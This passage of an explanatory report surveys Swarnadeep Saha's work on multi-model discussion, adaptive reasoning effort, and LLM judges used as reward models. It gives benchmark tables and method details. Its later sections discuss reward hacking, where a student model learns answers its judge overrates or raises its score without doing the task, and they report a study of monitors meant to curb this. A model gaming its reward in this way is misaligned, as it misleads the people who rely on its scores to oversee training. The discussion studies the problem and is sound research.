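Language models nearly always report high confidence, so the function $f$ spreads out the top of the range. A confidence of 1.0 stays 1.0, 0.95 becomes 0.8, and 0.7 becomes 0.3. Two models that answer "no" with confidence 0.7 therefore have a combined weight of 0.6 and are outvoted by one that answers "yes" with confidence 0.95, which has a weight of 0.8.

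The table gives accuracy on five datasets. The last two are algebra problems and questions about dates. In the debate row, copies of one model argue with each other, mostly following the method later published as *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024).

| Method | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75.6 | 73.3 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 89.0 |
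| Claude 2 alone, with eight examples | 74.3 | 68.3 | 84.7 | 64.7 | 78.7 |
| ChatGPT, most common of nine answers | 74.7 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Best debate among copies of one model | 71.3 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| ReConcile | 79.0 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 66.0 | 86.7 |

Each score comes from 100 questions, so a gap of one or two points means little. The large gaps on StrategyQA and the date questions also appeared on the full test sets. ReConcile scored 78.4% on StrategyQA and 84.5% on the date questions, compared with 72.7% and 77.9% for Claude 2, the best single participant.

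Using different models mattered more than any other part of the method. When three copies of ChatGPT replaced the three different models, accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 79.0% to 72.2%. Discussion also helped, since a vote on the initial answers scored 74.3%, but a third round brought no improvement over the second.

ReConcile makes three to nine model calls per question, according to the paper. The fairest comparison is with a single model given the same number of calls, and the nine-answer row comes close. But that row used ChatGPT, which was weaker than Claude 2 on all five datasets, so part of ReConcile's lead may come from including Claude 2.

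Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that a single model with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method across many tasks, and that discussion won only when the prompt contained no worked examples. The ReConcile results fit this finding on mathematics, where Claude 2 with eight examples came within two points of ReConcile. They fit less well on StrategyQA and date questions, where Claude 2 was still about five points behind after Chen and colleagues gave it eight of the specially chosen corrective explanations.

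### Training a small model on the discussion

One way to avoid running a discussion every time is to train a small model on past ones. In *MAGDi*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024) recorded ReConcile discussions among GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 as graphs. Each node is one model's reasoning in one round, labelled right or wrong, and an arrow runs from it to each node in the next round that drew on it. If the models agree at once, the graph has three unconnected nodes. After one round of discussion, it has six nodes and nine arrows.

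The team collected 1,000 graphs for each of five datasets and trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on progressively more of the graphs' contents.

| Training material | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| GPT-4's correct reasoning | 52.3 |
| All three models' correct reasoning before discussion | 53.8 |
| The same, plus correct reasoning after discussion | 54.8 |
| The same, plus wrong reasoning | 55.5 |
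| The same, plus the arrows | 56.9 |

The student learns from wrong reasoning by comparing it with correct reasoning. It gives every piece of reasoning a score between −1 and 1, and training penalises it by $\max(0,\,1-s^{+}+s^{-})$, where $s^{+}$ is the score of a correct piece and $s^{-}$ that of a wrong one. The penalty is zero once the correct piece scores at least one point higher. To make use of the arrows, the team attached a small network that predicts from a node and its neighbours whether the node's reasoning is right, and removed it after training.

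Some of these steps also add training text, which could explain their gains even if discussion has no special value. The last step uses the same text as the one before and adds only the record of who replied to whom, so extra text can't explain its 1.4-point gain.

The student wrote an average of 217 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while the discussions took 970. The saving in computation is even larger, since a small model needs less computation per token. But the student was much less accurate than its teachers, whose discussions averaged 79.2%. On GSM8K, the student scored 52.3% and the teachers 92.1%.

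### How much to think about each problem

MAGDi uses little computation for every answer, even for questions that warrant more. The same group's next project varied the effort within a single problem. In *System-1.x*, Saha, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B in three roles. A fast planner writes a plan directly. A slow planner first writes out a search, including dead ends and backtracking. A controller divides each problem into parts and sends the easy ones to the fast planner and the hard ones to the slow planner. The name refers to System 1 and System 2, psychologists' terms for quick and deliberate thinking.

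The user sets a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that determines how much goes to the slow planner. Nobody had labelled which parts of a problem are hard, so the team generated labels from a simple measure of hardness, $h$, such as the number of obstacles in a section of a maze. With $x=0.5$, the easier half of the training problems go entirely to the fast planner. In each of the others, a stretch covering half of the plan's steps goes to the slow planner. It runs from state $a$ to state $b$, chosen to maximise

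$$
h(a,b)-\big[h(\text{start},a)+h(b,\text{goal})\big]
$$

where $h(a,b)$ is the hardness of the section from $a$ to $b$. This puts the hardest possible stretch in the middle and leaves the easiest possible ones on either side.

The team measured planning effort by the number of states a planner visits. In small mazes, the fast planner found a valid path 48.7% of the time and visited about 3 states, while the slow one succeeded 94% of the time and visited 24.4. System-1.x succeeded 70.4% of the time with 13.6 states at $x=0.5$, and 75.7% of the time with 16.6 states at $x=0.75$. The slow planner succeeded 37.2% of the time when limited to 13.6 states, but this comparison favors System-1.x because the team enforced the limit by cutting off the slow planner's searches, and it had never been trained to work within one. When the controller sent everything to the slow planner, success rose from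 94% to 96.7%, so dividing the problem helped even without the fast planner.

In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the test problems needed longer plans than any in training. The fast planner solved 9% of them, and the slow planner solved 28% using 55 states. With 30 states, System-1.x solved 25% and the slow planner solved 13%.

By 2025 many commercial models could either answer directly or write out a long chain of thought first, and they often left the choice to the user. At FAIR, Saha worked with Weston and others on a test of whether models use this extra reasoning sensibly. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is, with a hard set of 550 puzzles and 60 competition mathematics problems.

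On the easy set, the score combines accuracy with brevity. For each limit $t$, the benchmark counts the share of answers that are correct and use fewer than $t$ thinking tokens, and then averages this share over all limits up to 1,000. In effect, a correct answer with no thinking earns 1, one that takes 300 tokens earns 0.7, and one that takes 1,000 or more earns nothing. The hard set counts accuracy alone. If $E$ is the easy score and $H$ the hard one, the overall score is

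$$
F_1=\frac{2EH}{E+H}
$$

which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for one weakness with the other strength.

| Model | Thinking tokens, easy set | Easy score | Hard score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
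| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 33 models, but the ranking is dated because newer models have since replaced most of them. Some of the pattern follows from how the team built the benchmark. They kept a type of puzzle only if a very small Qwen model with thinking beat a very large one without it by more than 10 points, which all but guarantees that models score badly on the hard set without thinking. The 1,000-token limit also affects the scores. Qwen3-235B got 98.3% of the easy questions right when thinking, but its score of 14.6 understates how useful it is to someone who doesn't mind waiting.

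The finding about what triggers long reasoning depends less on these choices. Models produced longer reasoning for questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact. Each irrelevant option in a multiple-choice question added about 42 tokens. This suggests that the length of the reasoning depended more on what a question looked like than on how hard it was.

Aggarwal and colleagues then tested six combinations of a model and an existing method for shortening its reasoning, and five lost accuracy on the hard set. The exception used AdaptThink, which rewards a model for skipping its reasoning when it can do so safely, and raised one small model's overall score from 24.5 to 38.3. Adding "don't overthink" to the prompt cut thinking on easy questions by 23% without reducing accuracy on them, while asking for step-by-step thinking lengthened it by 10%. A separate program that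 sent each question to the thinking or non-thinking mode of Qwen3 models scored 46.9 on average, where perfect sorting would have scored 61.2. Li, Tu and Ding (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, later reported less redundant reasoning and higher accuracy across nine other benchmarks, without further training the models.

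## Language models as judges and sources of reward

AdaptThink can safely reward a model for skipping its reasoning because a program can compare the model's final answer with a known correct one. Researchers call this kind of training signal a verifiable reward. Most requests to a chatbot, such as one for a travel article about Hawaii, have no single correct answer to check against, and paying people to compare thousands of long answers is slow and expensive. Developers therefore leave much of the grading to language models. A language model that scores or compares other models' answers is called an LLM judge, and developers can also use it as a reward model to train another model.

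The older kind of reward model outputs only a number. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and its penalty on each pair is

$$
-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)
$$

where $r_c$ is its score for the preferred answer, $r_r$ is its score for the other, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the probability is 0.73 and the penalty 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the penalty is 1.31. The model never has to work out why one answer is better. Since 2023 Saha has worked with Weston and others at Meta on judges that write out their reasoning first, on the theory that they are more accurate and harder to fool.

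### Splitting a judgment into parts

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023), the paper from Saha's 2023 internship, divides judging into three steps, each with its own prompt to the same model. The method, Branch-Solve-Merge (BSM), involves no training. In the branch step, the model sees only the question and lists criteria, such as clarity for an article or correctness for code. In the solve step, it scores both answers on one criterion at a time. The merge step adds up the scores or has the model weigh them. The program then repeats the scoring with the answers in the opposite order and declares a tie unless both runs pick the same winner.

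The team swapped the order of the answers because of position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They measured this bias as the share of pairs on which the verdict changed after a swap. They also measured length bias as how often a judge failed to choose the shorter answer when people had preferred it. The table shows results on writing questions from MT-Bench, a collection of two-turn conversations.

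| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Position bias (%) | Length bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, asked directly | 43 | 51.7 | 54.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, most common of several verdicts | 52 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B with BSM | 55 | 17.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 59 | 17.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4 with BSM | 62 | 17.0 | 36.8 |

The identical bias figures in the third and fourth rows are as the paper reports them. The second row uses as many samples as BSM has criteria, so it shows the effect of extra computation without splitting the evaluation by criterion. That extra computation accounts for 9 of the 12 points of added agreement, but for less than half of the reduction in either bias. Judging each criterion separately probably reduces length bias because a long answer can win on the length criterion and still lose on the others.

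GPT-4 gained little from Branch-Solve-Merge (BSM). The paper's headline gain of 26 points comes from science and technology questions, where BSM raised LLaMA-2's agreement with people from 46% to 72%, the same as GPT-4's. On questions about extracting information from a text, agreement was 55% for LLaMA-2 with BSM and 71% for GPT-4.

### Training on good and bad reasoning

Saha, Li and colleagues presented EvalPlanner at the ICML conference in 2025, in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. The method keeps the idea of writing the criteria first but trains the judge to do it well. The judge reads an instruction and writes a plan for evaluating answers to it before seeing any. It then applies the plan to two answers and gives a verdict.

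In the paper's example, a user describes a pub called The Phoenix and asks only for its name and type. One answer gives just those two items, and the other adds the location and price range. The judge's plan includes checking for unrequested information, so it picks the shorter answer.

Training needs pairs of answers in which the better one is known, and the team made about 22,000 such pairs without human labels. For math problems, they paired a solution that reached the correct answer with one that did not. For ordinary chat requests, they had a model alter the request slightly and answer the altered version. They then used that answer as the worse response to the original request, without confirming that it was worse in each case.

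For every pair, the judge wrote five plans and carried out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. The team treated reasoning that led to the right verdict as good and the rest as bad. They first trained the judge to imitate good examples, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred text more likely relative to rejected text. After a first round on 5,000 pairs, the improved judge wrote new reasoning on the other 17,000 for a second round. The two rounds of training raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, to 93.9%, compared with 92.5% when the team used all the pairs in one round. The original Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.0%, and the best earlier judge that writes text scored 93.4% after training on 84,000 pairs.

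In a smaller experiment with 2,500 mathematics prompts, writing out the reasoning helped a judge very little until it also learned from its bad reasoning. A judge trained to give only a verdict scored 86.2% on RewardBench, and one trained to imitate good reasoning scored 86.8%. Further training with DPO, which also used the bad reasoning, raised the second judge's score to 90.5%.

### A right answer for every judgment

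In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same pairs with a different training method. They observed that judging has a verifiable reward once the better answer in a pair is known, even if the original request had no right answer. Saha is the last-listed author of the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2026.

The judge writes several chains of thought about a pair of responses. Each chain gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the right verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and training favors chains that score above the group's average. If six of eight are right, the average is 0.75, so each right chain is 0.25 above it and each wrong one is 0.75 below. If all eight get the same reward, the judge learns nothing from that pair.

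The team also tried a stricter reward, which pays 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. On the pair about The Phoenix, where the short answer is better, the possible outcomes are:

| Verdict with the long answer first | Verdict with the short answer first | Ordinary reward, per order | Stricter reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Short | Long | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Long | Short | 0 and 1 | 0 |
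| Long | Long | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A judge that always picks the answer shown second falls in the second row, and gets half of the ordinary reward and none of the stricter one. The last row shows why the reward cannot depend on consistency alone, since a judge that always prefers the worse answer is perfectly consistent.

The two main J1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were trained on both orders but with only the ordinary reward. A separate 8B model was trained with the stricter reward. On pairs with checkable answers, this model changed its verdict after a swap 28.7% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the main 8B model. It was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs, compared with 39.1% for the main 8B model. The 70B model still changed its verdict on about one pair in five.

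When a judge scores each answer separately, from 0 to 10, the order of the answers can't affect the scores. The team trained such judges on the same pairs, giving a reward of 1 when the better answer got the higher score. The 8B version ranked 53.8% of the checkable pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%, outperforming both 8B judges that compared answers side by side.

The next table compares 70B judges with two other models. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of responses, and a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the better response in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The last two columns show the two halves of the PPE benchmark, one based on people's preferences and the other on correct answers.

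| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | PPE, people's preferences | PPE, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained as a judge | 85.4 | 48.6 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| EvalPlanner | 93.8 | 56.6 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model | 90.6 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, score only | – | – | 68.3 | 66.7 |

Training raised J1's scores by seven points on checking whether answers are correct, but barely changed them on predicting people's preferences. A model less than half its size that outputs only a score predicted preferences better, though it had trained on about ten times as many pairs. J1 therefore seems more useful for mathematics, where developers already have answer keys, than for travel writing, where they don't.

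### From judge to reward model

EvalPlanner and J1 tested judges on fixed sets of answers. Scoring is harder for a reward model, because training keeps shifting the answers it scores toward whatever earns a high score.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which Saha co-authored, uses a simpler, rule-based program to limit what the reward model can do. The program sorts answers into right and wrong, and the reward model, which outputs only a score, ranks the answers within each group. On problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 using the program alone and 54.6 using the reward model alone.

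*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) came from a larger FAIR project. Its method, RLLM, trains a reasoning judge with the J1 recipe and then uses that judge to train a second model, the student. The paper lists its 21 authors, including Saha, in alphabetical order, so the list does not show who did what.

The student, a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each hard problem in a set, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B marked them right or wrong. The team built a balanced set of 18,774 examples from these marked answers and trained Qwen3-32B to reason about each answer before predicting its mark. In this method, called on-policy judge training, the judge is trained on answers from the same model it will later grade. The judge then graded the student's new answers to 3,000 problems without reference answers. It scored each answer separately,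 as J1's most consistent judges had.

The comparison included judges trained off-policy (on other models' answers), untrained judges, and reward models that output only a score. The table gives the student's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

| Source of the reward | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best score-only reward model, 7B | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained judge | 35.7 |
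| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained judge | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained judge | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the student's answers | 43.4 |

Both off-policy judges had become more accurate on answers like those they trained on, but their students did slightly worse than the untrained judge's student. The on-policy judge's student scored 1.5 points higher overall than the untrained judge's, doing 6.6 points better on one competition and 3.5 points worse on another.

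The judge also had to be stronger than the student. When the team trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, the student scored 37.8%, a point lower than with the untrained version as judge. RLLM therefore provides limited evidence about supervising models more capable than their supervisors, since both the successful judge and the model that marked its training examples were far larger than the student.

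For chat requests, Aggarwal and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B compare its own answers in pairs, in both orders, and used each answer's average score as its reward. The student improved on two chat benchmarks and matched or beat students trained with score-only models on most measures. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 picked the winners, and people might have chosen differently.

### Whether a reasoning judge is harder to fool

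The RLLM results partly support the claim because the student improved at competition mathematics, where final answers have a fixed key, so it had not merely learned to get high scores from its judge. The judge's size cannot explain the whole advantage, because the 1.7B judge produced a better student than score-only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The Llama-3.1-8B judge did not, so having a language model explain its scores is not always enough.

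RM-Bench tests whether a judge can assess an answer's content without being misled by its detail and formatting. Llama-3.3-70B scored 77.5% on the easy pairs and 64.8% on the hard ones, while EvalPlanner, built on the same model, scored 81.1% and 84.3%. Tao and colleagues found that a score-only model designed for mathematics accepted 46% of wrong answers at a lenient threshold. At the strictest threshold they tried, it still accepted 18% of wrong answers and rejected more than a third of right ones.

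However, none of these experiments were designed to fool a reasoning judge. Training a student against a judge pushes the student toward answers the judge overrates, but RLLM's runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, with the student's long-reasoning mode switched off so that the judge could see its full output. The judge was trained on answers the student generated before this training began. As the student changes, its answers become less like those examples, and the off-policy results suggest that the judge's training then becomes less useful.

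Small error rates can also do more damage than expected. Aggarwal and colleagues used 168 disputed cases to test programs that decide whether a student's answer is equivalent to a reference answer. A small model built for this task agreed with people on 83% of them. Training with it as the source of reward reduced another student's average score from 13.3 to 9.5, whereas training with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with people on 95%, raised it to 31.8. A rule-based checker still raised the score to 16.3, although it agreed with people on only 6% of the cases, which the team had selected partly for its disagreements. This may be because the rule-based checker mostly rejects right answers, which wastes training, while a checker that accepts wrong answers teaches the student to repeat them.

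Finer-grained rewards are not a reliable defence against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. In the coding experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), giving models partial credit for each test passed did not significantly delay it.

A person could in principle catch a bad judgment by reading the judge's reasoning, which isn't possible with a score alone. But EvalPlanner and J1 reward only the verdict, not the steps that led to it. Because the judge chooses between just two answers, it can often reach the right verdict through a bad argument, and training will then reinforce that argument too. The doubts about the faithfulness of PRover's proofs also apply to this reasoning.

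### Saha's aims and the co-improvement proposal

Saha writes on a personal website that human language is "the ideal medium for reasoning, communication, and collaboration among agents". The judges use language this way, as the earlier teachers and discussion groups did, by writing out reasons that another model or a person can read.

Saha is interested in "co-improving" models, a term from the position paper by Weston and Foerster. Saha did not co-write the paper and may not share their views. Weston and Foerster want AI systems to work with human researchers at every stage, from choosing problems and designing benchmarks to running experiments and analysing errors. They propose measuring these collaborative skills and training for them, as developers already do for coding.

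They expect this to be faster because people and AI systems are currently good at different things, and safer because people can redirect the work at each step. The paper reports no experiments that test either prediction. They also expect the end result to be a superintelligent system that can improve itself, as in the approach they oppose, so their case for safety depends on what people accomplish along the way. A system skilled enough to be a good research partner might also need less human help.

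RLLM is closer to self-improvement than to co-improvement because models mark the examples, train the judge and grade the student. Weston and Foerster list the reliability of self-generated judgments among the open problems of self-improvement.

A search of talks, interviews and posts found no statement by Saha on AI risk or governance. In the limitations of the Branch-Solve-Merge paper, Saha and colleagues note that they did not address judging answers for safety, toxicity or bias.
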